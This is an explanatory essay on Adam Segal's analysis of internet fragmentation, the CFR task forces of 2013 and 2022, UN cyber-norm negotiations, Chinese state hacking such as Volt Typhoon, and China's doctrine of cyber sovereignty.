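# Adam Segal on cyber norms, internet fragmentation and China's cyber sovereignty

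## Can one open internet be kept? The task forces of 2013 and 2022

Adam Segal works on cyber policy and Chinese technology at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organisation and think tank based in New York. He holds its Ira A. Lipman chair in emerging technologies and national security and directs its Digital and Cyberspace Policy program. According to CFR's *Adam Segal* page, he has a doctorate in government from Cornell and was an arms control analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists before joining CFR. His books are *Digital Dragon* (2003), on China's high-technology companies, *Advantage* (2011), on American innovation and Asian competition, and *The Hacked World Order* (2016), on how states fight and trade through computer networks. From April 2023 to June 2024 he was a senior advisor in the State Department's cyber bureau, where he led the work on the US government's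 international cyberspace strategy.

Segal directed two Council on Foreign Relations task forces on American policy towards the internet. The first concluded in *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet* (June 2013) that Washington still had time to keep the network open and global. The second concluded in *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (July 2022) that the era of the global internet was over.

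Both reports present the views of a CFR task force rather than Segal's alone. Members endorse "the general policy thrust and judgments reached by the group", but they may reject particular findings or add a view of their own. Richard Haass, then CFR's president, wrote in the foreword to the 2022 report that Segal was its author. The wording of that report is therefore largely Segal's, but its positions are ones that 25 people, many of them from technology companies, universities and investment firms, could endorse. The articles Segal wrote alone are better evidence of his own views.

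### Who runs the internet, and how it can divide

No single body runs the internet. Engineers, companies and universities work out its technical standards together, and a non-profit organisation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), coordinates the names and numbers that computers use to find one another. Governments take part as one group among several in this system, which is called multistakeholder governance. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript of the 2013 launch, Samuel Palmisano, a former head of IBM, explained that the standards are voluntary but everybody follows them because firms that ignore them do badly. Multilateral governance would move the decisions into agreements among governments, preferably at the UN.

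Supporters of the two models clashed in Dubai in December 2012, at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Stewart Patrick wrote in *The Future of Internet Governance* that a majority of states voted there to shift authority over critical aspects of the internet from ICANN, which they saw as American-dominated, to the ITU. Some wanted a fairer say, but in Patrick's reading Russia, China and Saudi Arabia wanted cover for cracking down on dissent. Segal wrote in *Defending an Open, Global Internet* that other countries signed because they lacked technical expertise, and he thought the United States could win them over. He also noted that Beijing had started preparing almost three years ahead, while Washington named the head of its delegation that August.

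"Fragmentation" can mean two different things, and a good part of the dispute over the 2022 report comes from confusing them. The first happens through law and policing, as when a government blocks websites, orders companies to keep citizens' data on servers inside the country (data localisation), or cuts connections during a protest. People in different countries then see different things, but their networks still share the same technical system. The Internet Protocol still gives every device an address, and networks still use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. The second would split the technical system itself through rival protocols or address books, so that a message leaving one network could not find its destination on another. A newspaper that Beijing blocks still has its address, but Chinese users can't reach it. That is harmful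 too, but it would need a different remedy from a technical split.

### 2013: a closing window

Palmisano chaired the first task force with John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence. Its members included people from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, AT&T, ICANN and several universities. They released their report the day before Barack Obama met Xi Jinping in California.

The task force's case for openness was largely economic. The United States had invented and shaped the internet, and American companies led the internet industry. The task force estimated that the internet economy made up 4.7 percent of American GDP and would reach 5.4 percent in 2016, and that the number of people online would double to five billion by the end of the decade. Members thought the economic argument might also be the strongest one to use with other governments. Segal cited a survey of 325 businesses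 operating in China, in which 55 percent reported that internet restrictions hurt their ability to do business at least somewhat.

This rested on a theory about how China would change. At the launch, Palmisano predicted that Chinese companies expanding abroad would need an open internet and so would come to support one. Negroponte put some hope in a growing middle class that shared American values. Chinese companies did expand abroad, supplying 5G equipment worldwide and producing TikTok. But Beijing kept its filters at home, and Chinese firms could profit from openness abroad without asking for it in China.

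The task force did foresee fragmentation. Anya Schmemann, in *CFR Report on Protecting an Open and Global Internet Released Today*, listed China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among the states "territorializing cyberspace", and added that democracies such as India, Turkey and Thailand had restricted some kinds of information. Members warned that governments were using the threat of cyberattack to justify controlling information, and that the United States was running out of time to lead.

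The 2013 task force made some ninety recommendations under four headings. It said the United States should build a cyber alliance of like-minded governments, companies and civil society groups, and write the free flow of data into every future trade agreement, with protection for privacy and intellectual property. It also wanted the United States to defend multistakeholder governance while making room in it for emerging internet powers. American industry should organise its own defence against attacks, it said, and the leading nations should agree on norms for conduct in cyberspace. Segal was asked at the launch which agreements would include the data rules. He named the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact then under negotiation, and the planned agreement between the United States and the European Union.

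The members had finished writing before Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from American technology firms. His first disclosures reached the press in the same week as the report. The plan relied on the companies' willingness to work with Washington and on other countries' trust in American technology, and the disclosures damaged both. Segal (2022), in *From Defending the Open Internet to Confronting the Reality of a Fragmented Cyberspace*, recalled that the firms began to present themselves as global actors, fought data requests in court and put end-to-end encryption on phones and messaging apps. He thought most of the bad feeling had gone by 2022, but the memory of it helps to explain why the second task force hesitated to tie foreign policy goals to the private sector. In Europe the disclosures raised suspicion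 of American services. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and its highest court struck down arrangements for moving Europeans' data to the United States in two rulings, Schrems I and Schrems II.

### 2022: a coalition in place of a global network

Nathaniel Fick, of the software company Elastic, and Jami Miscik, of the advisory firm Kissinger Associates, chaired the second task force. A week before publication, Joe Biden nominated Fick as ambassador for cyberspace, and Segal joined the State Department the following year. Only three of the 25 members had also sat on the 2013 panel: Segal, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye and the security specialist Neal Pollard. The change of verdict therefore came from a largely different group of people.

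The task force's first reason for declaring the global internet finished was that many governments, including close US allies, had never wanted the American version. France and Germany insisted early on that US platforms remove Nazi material, and such demands led to an internet that shows people different content depending on where they are. Europe later adopted the GDPR and began projects to replace American cloud services. Authoritarian states went further. China built the technical and legal means to censor traffic at its border, and Russia passed a Sovereign Internet Law in 2019 that requires annual tests of the country's ability to disconnect. The task force was just as struck by what democracies did. Germany threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for leaving up plainly criminal content, and Indian officials suspended the internet as many as 164 times in 2019 and 2020,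 for over 13,000 hours. Segal (2022) opened his own article, *The Internet Is Fragmented. What Should the United States Do Now?*, with India, where police had just arrested the journalist Mohammed Zubair over his tweets.

American policy had not stopped any of this. The United States had paid for anti-censorship tools since the Bush years, and the Obama administration alone spent over $100 million on them and on encryption. In April 2022 the Biden administration and about sixty other governments signed a Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which restated the old ideal of one open internet. The task force agreed with its spirit but saw no reason to expect results, because the declaration was not binding and Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa had not signed it.

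The policy that followed had three parts. The first was a coalition of trusted partners. The second combined more pressure on attackers with some self-imposed limits, including talks with rivals about keeping cyber operations away from nuclear command systems. The third was to fix problems at home by making digital competition part of national security strategy and giving internet and cloud providers incentives to clean up malicious traffic on their networks.

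The coalition is the original part of the task force's proposal. The members wanted a trade bloc for data, perhaps starting from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement among Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Critics have sometimes misdescribed it as an alliance of democracies. Partners would let data cross borders freely, give up protectionist localisation rules and stop demanding companies' source code. They could keep different privacy laws so long as they regulated the internet openly and under the rule of law. The task force hoped that access to a market that included the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe would draw in Brazil and India, which declarations of principle had failed to do. An international cybercrime centre and aid for digital infrastructure would be further inducements.

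The design is clever, but its obvious weak point is its reliance on trade agreements. The 2013 group had relied on them too, and the United States later withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the pact Segal had named at the launch. The 2022 group found that the country had taken itself "out of the game" on digital trade, and listed domestic inaction as one of the two main dangers to its plan. The other was a failure to settle differences with Europe, in which case Washington could turn to India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

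Segal compared the two reports a month after the second appeared and found their recommendations similar but their expectations "drastically different". He wrote that the earlier report overlooked the damage that state-backed information operations and disinformation could do to democracies. It had also treated China mainly as a thief of trade secrets and a censor at home. In 2013 Beijing already claimed a right to cyber sovereignty, but it had not yet begun to export its controls or developed its body of data law. On rereading, he was struck most by "a sense of lost possibility and influence".

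### What the figures measure

As evidence of disconnection, Segal and the task force both cited Access Now, a digital rights group, which counted at least 182 deliberate internet shutdowns in 34 countries in 2021, compared with 196 in 25 countries in 2018. These figures were an odd choice because the total had fallen, although more governments were shutting down the internet.

Later counts support the argument much more strongly. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) reports a record 313 internet shutdowns in 2025, and Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026) gives the number of countries with shutdowns in 2024.

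| Year | Shutdowns | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 196 | 25 |
| 2021 | 182 | 34 |
| 2024 | 304 | 55 |
| 2025 | 313 | 52 |

Shutdowns also last longer. Seventy-five of those from 2025 were still running when 2026 began, compared with 54 at the start of 2025. But Myanmar and India account for just over half of the 2025 total, and counts vary widely between trackers. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker listed only 96, in 14 countries, from January 2025 to early 2026. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, because Access Now includes blocks on single platforms. Access Now's total may still be far too low for Russia, where it had catalogued 20 shutdowns by the Russian authorities but suspected there were hundreds or thousands.

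The other standard measure comes from Freedom House, an American non-profit that scores countries on access, censorship and users' rights. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reported the measure's sixteenth yearly decline in a row, with conditions worse in 16 of 38 countries and better in 8. In the previous edition, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), conditions worsened in 27 of 72 countries and improved in 17. Freedom House dropped 34 countries between the two editions, so the change in those proportions is not good evidence of a trend. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, reported from the new edition that 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates free.

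All of these numbers measure repression. They are weak evidence about data localisation and no evidence about whether the network is still connected. A figure in the 2022 report itself suggests that it is: data flows across borders grew roughly 112-fold between 2008 and 2020, when, by the task force's account, the global internet was coming to an end. The task force's claim holds up if it means the end of a political ideal, the hope that one set of liberal rules would spread along with the cables, but it is wrong, or at least premature, as a description of the cables and protocols.

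A technically whole network is less reassuring than it used to be, judging by Iran. During the war that began in February 2026, the authorities cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days. By May, telecoms companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages that reached the outside world at five times the normal price, to customers who consented to surveillance. Iran could do this because it controlled the gateways, and it needed no rival protocol. Vesteinsson describes Russia building something similar, with a register of approved services that providers must keep running while the rest are blocked, and Kyrgyzstan routing all foreign traffic through one state company. Yet the Iranian government went to some trouble to keep its own elite connected, which suggests that even a government this hostile to the open internet can't leave it entirely.

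### The case for keeping the goal

The fullest reply to the 2022 report came within two months, from Jason Pielemeier and Chris Riley, who had both worked on internet freedom at the State Department. Pielemeier heads the Global Network Initiative, which Segal had praised at the 2013 launch for enlisting companies in the cause of openness, and Riley is a former policy director at Mozilla. *In Defense of the Global, Open Internet* (Pielemeier and Riley, 2022) accepted most of the task force's individual proposals but objected to giving up the aim of a single open internet.

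They argued that sorting countries into friends and outsiders goes against the way the internet works, because its core protocols exist above all to maintain interconnection. It would also be messy in practice, as the squabbling over invitations to Biden's 2021 Summit for Democracy had shown. Worse, it would concede the principle China and Russia had been pressing for, that each state or bloc may have its own internet. Most governments had not yet chosen between a free model and a controlled one. If Washington told them that division was inevitable, it was as likely to push them towards control as away from it, and it would abandon people in repressive states who were trying to exercise their rights.

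They also worried that time and money spent on pressing adversaries would not go to poorer countries whose only offer of network infrastructure came from China. For every setback like Myanmar's, they wrote, there is usually an opening like Sri Lanka's, and the United States should be ready to help when one comes. They argued that a free internet need not be lawless, because human rights law allows restrictions that are clearly stated, serve a legitimate purpose, are proportionate and leave someone accountable. Those tests are also the clearest way to tell a German content law from a Chinese one. They attributed the report's bleakness partly to the task force's membership, which included no digital rights activists. Techdirt's *Can We Save A Truly Global Internet?* agreed with them and added that Beijing and Moscow would treat an American retreat as proof that they had been right.

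The two camps agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Pielemeier and Riley grant that "the walls of repression have grown taller" and that the United States has fallen behind Europe on privacy law. The task force never claimed that the protocols had split, although it blurred the point by writing of authoritarian regimes "creating a separate network". Their main factual dispute is over whether online repression will last. Pielemeier and Riley think it is fragile and ultimately temporary, while the task force thought Washington could neither stop nor reverse the trend. Four more years of decline favour the task force. Bangladesh is the best evidence for the critics, because it made the largest gain in the Freedom House scores two years running after a student-led uprising removed Sheikh Hasina. The critics had this sort of opening in mind, although Bangladeshis created it themselves.

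The two sides also differ over what moves an undecided government. The critics emphasize the example and language of the United States, while Segal and his colleagues trusted market access and security assistance more. The record is awkward for the critics, because sixteen straight years of decline puts its start around 2011, when Washington was still promoting and funding the open internet. Perhaps the decline would have been worse without that effort, but no one can test this. The charge that the task force wanted to wall the internet off seems unfair, since the main purpose of its plan was to recruit India and Brazil. Each side also accused the other of favoring an arrangement that shut countries out. Pielemeier and Riley liked the 2022 Declaration because it forced no country to choose a side, but the task force found it too exclusive to balance China and Russia.

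Some signatories of the 2022 report wanted to keep more of the old aim of one open internet than its headline suggests. In an additional view, Nye, joined by Amy Zegart of Stanford and the lawyer Guillermo Christensen, wrote that the open global internet may be over but that even adversaries still have a selfish interest in communicating. They pointed to a proposed norm against attacking the internet's core infrastructure. The issue had come up that spring, when Ukraine asked ICANN to disconnect Russia. ICANN refused, and Pielemeier and Riley thought that keeping the network whole is typically the better choice in such cases.

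## Do UN cyber norms restrain states?

Nye and his co-signatories wanted a norm against attacking the internet's core. It would join a list of norms that governments have been negotiating at the UN since 2004. For most of that time, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) did this work, meeting in six rounds. It grew from 15 members to 25, and the five permanent members of the Security Council always had seats. Formally, the experts advised the UN secretary-general and did not negotiate for their governments. But they issued reports only by consensus, so any one expert could block a report.

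The GGE dealt with both international law, which binds states, and cyber norms, which are political promises that a state can break without breaking any law. In 2013 the experts agreed for the first time that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace. Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, told a congressional commission that Washington and Beijing soon interpreted this differently. American officials argued that accepting the Charter also meant accepting the Geneva Conventions and the law of armed conflict, while Chinese officials talked about state authority and non-interference.

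In 2015 the next group agreed on eleven norms. Segal stresses four that Washington had promoted. A state should not damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. It should help other countries investigate attacks, and it should take responsibility for operations launched from its territory. The other seven cover topics such as supply chains, human rights and reporting software flaws. China and Russia, annoyed that the United States kept naming their hackers, got a line into the report saying that accusations against states "should be substantiated".

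### The 2017 deadlock

The United States did not want new norms from the next round. Michele Markoff of the State Department said the world did not need "a continual norms machine", and she pressed the group to explain how existing law worked in practice. The experts disagreed over three parts of that law, which Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) describes.

- **Self-defence.** Article 51 of the Charter lets a state use force when it suffers an armed attack. Nobody has settled how destructive a cyber operation must be to count as one.
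- **Countermeasures.** These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as hacking into another state's network, which a victim may take to make that state stop breaking the law. A victim that picks the wrong culprit becomes a lawbreaker itself, even if the mistake was reasonable.
- **The law of armed conflict**, also called international humanitarian law. It governs how the parties fight once a war has begun, whoever started it, and requires them, for example, to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

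Only Cuba published its reasons for objecting. Its expert said that the draft treated malicious hacking as equivalent to armed attack and would legitimise war and unilateral force in cyberspace. Markoff did not name the objectors. Segal, in *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends in Deadlock*, written within days of the collapse, thought it "safe to assume" that China and Russia were among them. In his account, China had never liked the idea that international law applied and had begun retreating from the 2013 report almost at once. Russia had just been caught hacking the Democratic National Committee, and he thought it unlikely to help define countermeasures that the United States might then use against it. The claim about China is better supported, because China's representative had proposed deleting every reference to international law from the 2015 report. The claim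 about Russia is a reasonable guess based on circumstances.

The lawyers writing in Just Security also thought the failure was political. They argued that no international lawyer could deny in 2017 that all three bodies of law cover cyber operations. They said Cuba had confused the rules on going to war with the rules on fighting one, which restrain armies but don't authorize war. They saw doubts about who carried out an attack as a problem of evidence, which the law already handles by holding states responsible for their mistakes. If they are right, the deadlock took no legal right away from any victim. But they concede that the real difficulty is working out when and how these rules apply to computers, which was the discussion Washington had hoped to start.

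In *Can the World Agree Upon Cyberspace Norms?*, Creemers (2017) put more of the blame on mutual distrust. China and Russia know they are weaker than the American military and see hacking as a cheap way to offset some of its strength. A rule limiting cyber operations would therefore hurt them more than it hurt the United States. They also found the American proposals hypocritical, and pointed to Stuxnet, the malware that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility, to the Snowden disclosures and to a leaked collection of NSA hacking tools. More generally, Creemers argued that diplomats can't create a norm by drafting it, since norms form through what states repeatedly do. This is a useful corrective to Segal's 2017 article, which is shrewd about Chinese and Russian motives but contains little about how American conduct looked to them.

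### Was it a dead end?

Segal wrote that the UN process "seems to have reached a dead end". Joseph Nye disagreed in *Controlling cyber conflict*, published in The Strategist in August 2017. He granted that the GGE had grown unwieldy, but pointed out that states had needed about two decades to reach their first nuclear agreements, and that the first attempts at the UN had failed then too. Despite the one failed report, he expected progress to come through many forums at once.

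Nye was right that the process would survive. Russia proposed an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any UN member could join, while the United States proposed another GGE, and the General Assembly approved both. Many people feared that the two bodies would write competing norms. By Segal's own account in 2022, that did not happen, because their chairs coordinated closely. The OEWG's 2021 report reaffirmed the 2015 norms but left out the law of armed conflict, one of the three subjects that had prevented agreement on the 2017 report. The GGE's last report, issued the same year with Russian and Chinese experts in the group, did note that this law applies in situations of armed conflict.

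A second OEWG ended in July 2025 with states agreeing, again by consensus, to set up a permanent successor. The General Assembly established this body, the Global Mechanism, in December 2025. It runs in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Its two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states build the capacity to protect it, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

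Old disputes carried over into the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security. Russia opened the organisational session in March 2026 by disputing how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Most delegations wanted to put the existing framework into practice, and only China gave equal weight to developing it further. The first full plenary, in July, went better. Delegates adopted a two-year agenda and López confirmed the leaders of both thematic groups, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. But Russia again called for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from the Russian side.

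EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* concludes that the dispute between states that want to implement the current norms and those that want a treaty has been "transferred into a permanent venue". The consensus rule gives every state a veto there. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, and a single unexplained objection was enough to exclude an applicant. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or respond to attacks, so they have the expertise the thematic groups need.

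Segal dismissed the UN forum too early. He was more accurate about the law, since governments still haven't agreed how countermeasures or self-defence work in cyberspace. Nye's nuclear comparison has proved less accurate than his main prediction. Nye dated the cyber problem from the late 1990s. By the same point in the nuclear age, governments had signed binding treaties on testing, proliferation and missiles, whereas the UN has produced no binding limit on state cyber operations.

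### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

A forum can survive without changing how states behave. The best evidence that a cyber norm can change Chinese behaviour is a deal between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, made outside the UN.

The United States distinguishes spying for national security, which it expects of every government, from stealing company secrets to help a country's own firms, which it calls illegitimate. After hackers suspected of working for China took the records of the Office of Personnel Management, the director of national intelligence said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese". For commercial theft, however, the Justice Department in 2014 indicted five officers of a People's Liberation Army (PLA) unit, to which the security firm Mandiant had traced attacks on 115 American companies in 2013. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Washington was about to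 sanction Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials, just before Xi's first summit there. Beijing sent a high-ranking Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. In September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of business secrets for commercial advantage.

The security company FireEye counted sixty break-ins in February 2013 by the Chinese groups it tracked, and fewer than ten in May 2016. The fall seems to have begun before the agreement between Xi and Obama, so Segal credits the reorganisation of the Chinese military as much as American pressure. Beijing was gathering the PLA's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force to concentrate on preparing for war, and moving espionage to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. On this account, Xi offered Obama a change he had already planned, and Chinese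 hackers meant only to stop getting caught. Some of the apparent decline may also reflect better concealment.

By 2018 the theft was back, aimed at aerospace, semiconductors and other industries that Beijing wanted to build. Segal offers a second explanation, which fits less easily with the first. Once the Trump administration had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment and technology purchases, China may have seen little to gain from keeping its word. That would mean the promise restrained China somewhat while the wider relationship was worth protecting. Public evidence can't show which explanation is right. Under either one, China held back out of self-interest, and there is little sign that Beijing ever accepted the American distinction between good and bad spying. In a Hoover Institution (2025) interview, Segal said that the leaked threat of high-level sanctions had probably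 led China to negotiate.

### Volt Typhoon and the wording of the norm

In May 2023 the US government publicly warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had penetrated American infrastructure. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) treats the warning as the moment when the Chinese cyber threat matured. A separate campaign, Salt Typhoon, broke into telecoms companies to collect intelligence. According to *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American officials still could not say with confidence two years later that those hackers had gone.

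Salt Typhoon is a spying operation, and Segal says that Washington can't easily condemn political and military spying when it does the same. Volt Typhoon's hackers left malware in ports and other systems, a practice called pre-positioning, so that China could cause disruption during a war over Taiwan, slow decisions in Washington and remind American leaders that the fighting would not stay in the western Pacific. In its 2026 threat assessment, cited in *Joseph Lin Testimony* (Lin, 2026), the US intelligence community expects that American intervention in such a war would probably bring "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transport.

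China had signed up to a norm on critical infrastructure, but Segal told the Hoover Institution that it is "not very constraining". He said that the norm prohibits interference in peacetime, that interference is a high threshold, and that Beijing could say its hackers were on the systems but had not interfered with them. He noticed that American officials called Volt Typhoon escalatory and dangerous but did not say it had broken a norm.

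The wording of the 2015 report favors China even more than his paraphrase does. Under the report, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to their obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in providing services to the public. Planting code in a water company's network might count as "interference", but it hardly counts as damage or impairment while the water is still running. The text also doesn't mention peacetime, as Washington did when presenting its proposals.

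Volt Typhoon is harder to reconcile with China's own view of international law, which tends to treat sovereignty as a binding rule that even a cyber operation with slight effects would violate. By that standard, Volt Typhoon broke international law as soon as its operators gained access. The United States is poorly placed to make this argument because it regards sovereignty as a principle that does not forbid every operation on another state's territory, and Segal has no doubt that it pre-positions too. Both governments therefore benefit from the gap in the norm. If Creemers is right that norms grow out of practice, both are helping to establish that this kind of intrusion is acceptable.

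### Adversaries first, or friends?

After the 2017 deadlock, Segal described a debate inside the US government about which states to build norms with first. One side wanted to start with adversaries, the states most likely to do harm. The other wanted a coalition of "good guys" that would follow the norms and deter attacks by responding together when others broke them. Segal did not choose between them at the time, though he saw the White House leaning towards the coalition.

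In 2022 Segal told the congressional commission that the UN talks had done more to define acceptable behaviour among allies than to constrain adversaries. The second CFR task force reached the same conclusion that summer. The claim about adversaries is well supported, because Russia, China, Iran and North Korea all kept hacking despite years of indictments and public accusations.

Segal's point about friends needs more qualification than he gave it. He acknowledged that a number of close American allies practise commercial cyber espionage. Allies have become more willing to join in accusations, which is a real gain. Thirteen other countries joined or supported the American attribution of one Chinese campaign in December 2018, and in 2021 NATO took part for the first time, over an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. But NATO only acknowledged what its members had said about China,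 and the EU said only that the attack had come from Chinese territory. Segal expected allies to stay reluctant to impose sanctions, because they trade heavily with China and fear retaliation. The coalition agrees on the rules but seldom punishes anyone for breaking them, so it falls short of the deterrent its advocates had in mind.

### Limits that rivals might accept

The 2022 task force looked for self-imposed limits that states might keep out of self-interest, because breaking them could bring disaster on everyone. It wanted the United States to consult its allies and then declare that it would not carry out destructive attacks on election infrastructure or the international financial system. It also proposed talks with China and Russia on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which nuclear forces receive their orders.

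The election norm is narrower than it sounds. Russia's theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee would not have broken the norm, because it destroyed no election machinery. The case for protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is stronger. Segal's August 2022 article describes the danger when two nuclear powers are already fighting a conventional war.

1. One of them is tempted to break into the other's NC3 systems, either to learn what its nuclear forces are doing or to stop them from firing.
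2. The defender finds the intruder but can't be sure of the purpose, because a hacker who has come to watch may look much like one preparing to disable the system.
3. The defender fears that it will soon be unable to order a retaliatory strike, the threat of which is supposed to deter a nuclear attack in the first place.
4. It now has a reason to launch its weapons while its orders still get through.

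This could happen without either side wanting a nuclear war, and the risk grows as command systems depend on more digital equipment. The second step depends on a misreading, so a ban on sabotage alone would not be enough. The task force therefore proposed limits on all cyber operations against these systems, including spying. That would close the gap that Volt Typhoon exploits in the infrastructure norm. But intelligence agencies would have to give up some of their most valuable targets, with no obvious way for either side to check that the other had done so. The two sides do share an interest here, but it may not be enough to get the agencies to agree.

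Segal thought such understandings would need direct talks between the people who run cyber operations, and told the commission that those talks should take priority over the UN process. Earlier attempts were not encouraging. When the Pentagon briefed Chinese officers on its cyber doctrine in 2014, the PLA did not reciprocate. China cancelled a military dialogue on cyber issues after the indictments that May. An expert group created by the 2015 summit met once, and the PLA sent people from its foreign affairs office rather than its hackers.

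His most recent work puts more weight on defence. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 CFR report, Ferren, Segal and Doshi found that American attempts to deter China had not changed its behaviour. They proposed improving how information about Chinese campaigns is shared; doing more to disrupt Chinese hackers, backed by sanctions and export controls; holding companies liable for selling insecure technology; and rebuilding the federal workforce. UN norms are not among the report's four pillars.

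On 18 September Segal presented the findings in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. He complained that Donald Trump had weakened any warning to Beijing by treating American and Chinese hacking as equivalent. In May Trump had told reporters that he said to Xi, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". Segal had said much the same about pre-positioning in his Hoover interview, so he can't be disputing Trump's facts. But a president who says this publicly makes it harder for American diplomats to argue that China should stop.

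## What China means by cyber sovereignty, and how far it has spread

At the UN, Chinese diplomats kept bringing up sovereignty when American ones wanted to discuss the law of armed conflict. Cyber sovereignty also concerns the broader question of who should run the internet. Its usual definition comes from *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping* (2015), Xi's speech opening the second World Internet Conference, an annual meeting that the Chinese government holds in Wuzhen. Xi said that countries have the right to "independently choose their own path of cyber development", to regulate the internet and make policy for it as they see fit, and to take part in governing it internationally on an equal footing.

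Xi based cyber sovereignty on the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. He concluded that no country should pursue "cyber hegemony", interfere in another's internal affairs or support cyber activities that undermine another's national security.

### The case for the principle

The argument is better than its Western critics usually allow. Every government regulates its broadcasters and banks, and it is not obvious why websites should be exempt. Xi also complained that the existing rules hardly reflect the interests of most countries, and history partly supports him. Hulvey (2022) recounts in *Cyber Sovereignty* that the United States set up ICANN as a private body and for years kept it under contract to the Commerce Department. Other governments got seats on an advisory committee. The engineers who write the core protocols decide by "rough consensus and running code", and states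 have no vote. American companies set the rules for posts on the big social networks.

Chinese leaders saw protesters use Facebook and Twitter to organise the Arab Spring, and saw Washington pay for software that gets around censorship. The Snowden disclosures followed. To Chinese leaders, an internet run by firms and engineers looks largely American-run.

Some of this is out of date. The Obama administration gave up the ICANN contract, and ICANN refused to disconnect Russia in 2022, which a tool of Western policy would be unlikely to do. A more basic weakness is that Xi was asking for equality among governments, which does nothing for a Chinese user whose post a censor has deleted. Xi did say that states should respect people's right to express themselves, but within the law, which the Communist Party controls. His rule against undermining other countries' security is also hard to reconcile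 with Volt Typhoon.

It isn't clear that China has a single worked-out doctrine. Jinghan Zeng, Tim Stevens and Yaru Chen surveyed the Chinese-language debate in 2017 and found the concept fragmented and underdeveloped. Xi's speech can be read in several ways. He wanted a multilateral system "with multi-party participation" and listed companies, engineers, non-governmental groups and individual citizens among the parties. Yet Hulvey concludes that the Party wants cooperation only in bodies that belong to governments. Wang (2020) argues that the phrase is fairly new but follows an "entrenched core rationale" of extensive control for the sake of social stability and the regime's legitimacy. These findings are compatible, because Chinese leaders know what they want at home, and the principle is vague enough for many other governments to agree with it.

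### Four goals and the means to reach them

In *When China Rules the Web*, a 2018 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Segal sees four goals behind Chinese policy. One is to control information, so that the internet guides opinion and helps the economy but no one can use it to organise against the Party. In 2017, as the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo was dying, censors deleted his picture from online chats.

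China also wants to protect its networks from attack and to stop depending on foreign technology. Snowden's disclosures linked these goals by strengthening the belief that a network built on American products could never be secure. In 2016 China spent $228 billion on imported chips, more than on imported oil. When the Trump administration cut the telecoms manufacturer ZTE off from American components in April 2018, the company stopped most of its operations until Trump reversed course in June.

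The last goal is influence over the rules abroad. Segal places cyber sovereignty under this goal, as the principle that would justify moving decisions to the UN. This goal conflicts with the first, because the more firmly the Party controls Chinese technology companies, the less other governments trust their equipment. Segal also expected Chinese spy services to be tempted by the data those companies would carry.

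The main domestic instrument is the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017. It requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal and other important data inside China, where the government can easily access it. Network products and services must pass security reviews. Draft regulations in July 2017 expanded the definition of critical infrastructure from obvious cases such as energy and finance to news media, health-care companies and cloud providers. Foreign firms worried about the cost, and that inspections might let the Chinese government steal their intellectual property. Security reviews can be used to find real vulnerabilities or simply to favour Chinese suppliers, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened.

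According to Segal, Beijing prefers to work through the UN abroad because governments there outrank companies and civil society groups, and because China can collect the votes of developing countries, many of which also want more control over the internet. China first builds support in smaller groups. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and Central Asian states, sent the UN draft codes of conduct for information security in 2011 and 2015. Through BRICS, China can regularly make its case to Brazil, India and South Africa.

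Segal expected trade and investment to matter more than any of this diplomacy. Under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build infrastructure across Asia and beyond, officials encouraged companies to build a "digital Silk Road" of cables, mobile networks, data centres and smart cities. By 2018 ZTE was working in more than 50 of the 64 countries on the route. It supplied surveillance, mapping, cloud storage or data analysis to cities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Laos, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Turkey. But Segal noted that companies started much of this business themselves, for profit, and that Beijing often failed to turn their contracts into political influence.

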